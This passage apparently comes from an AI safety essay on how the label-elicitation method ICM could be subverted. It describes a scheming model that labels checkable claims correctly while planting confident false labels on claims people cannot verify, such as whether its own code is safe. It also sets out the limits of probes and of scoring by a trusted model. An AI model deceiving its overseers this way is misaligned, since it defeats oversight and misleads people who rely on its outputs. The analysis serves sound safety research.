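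ICM would be especially vulnerable because the same model proposes the labels and scores them. A scheming model could label the 95 checkable claims correctly, choose false labels for the other five, and give those labels high probabilities. The false labels need not match popular belief and could concern anything the model was hiding, such as whether a piece of its own code was safe. To do this, the model would have to recognize which claims people can't check and lie consistently across many separate prompts. Restarting the search wouldn't help, because every run relies on the same model.

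There is no obvious reason why a base model, trained only to predict text, would do this. The risk is greater with models that have had further training, and those may also be the models whose knowledge people most want to elicit.

Probes might still find the truth in a scheming model's activations, as they did in the models that answered wrongly for Bob, but those models had not learned to hide anything from a probe. A separate, trusted model could also score the labels, as Qiu and colleagues did with GPT-5's solutions. But GPT-5's solutions were not written to defeat that check, and a weaker model may lack the knowledge the user wants.
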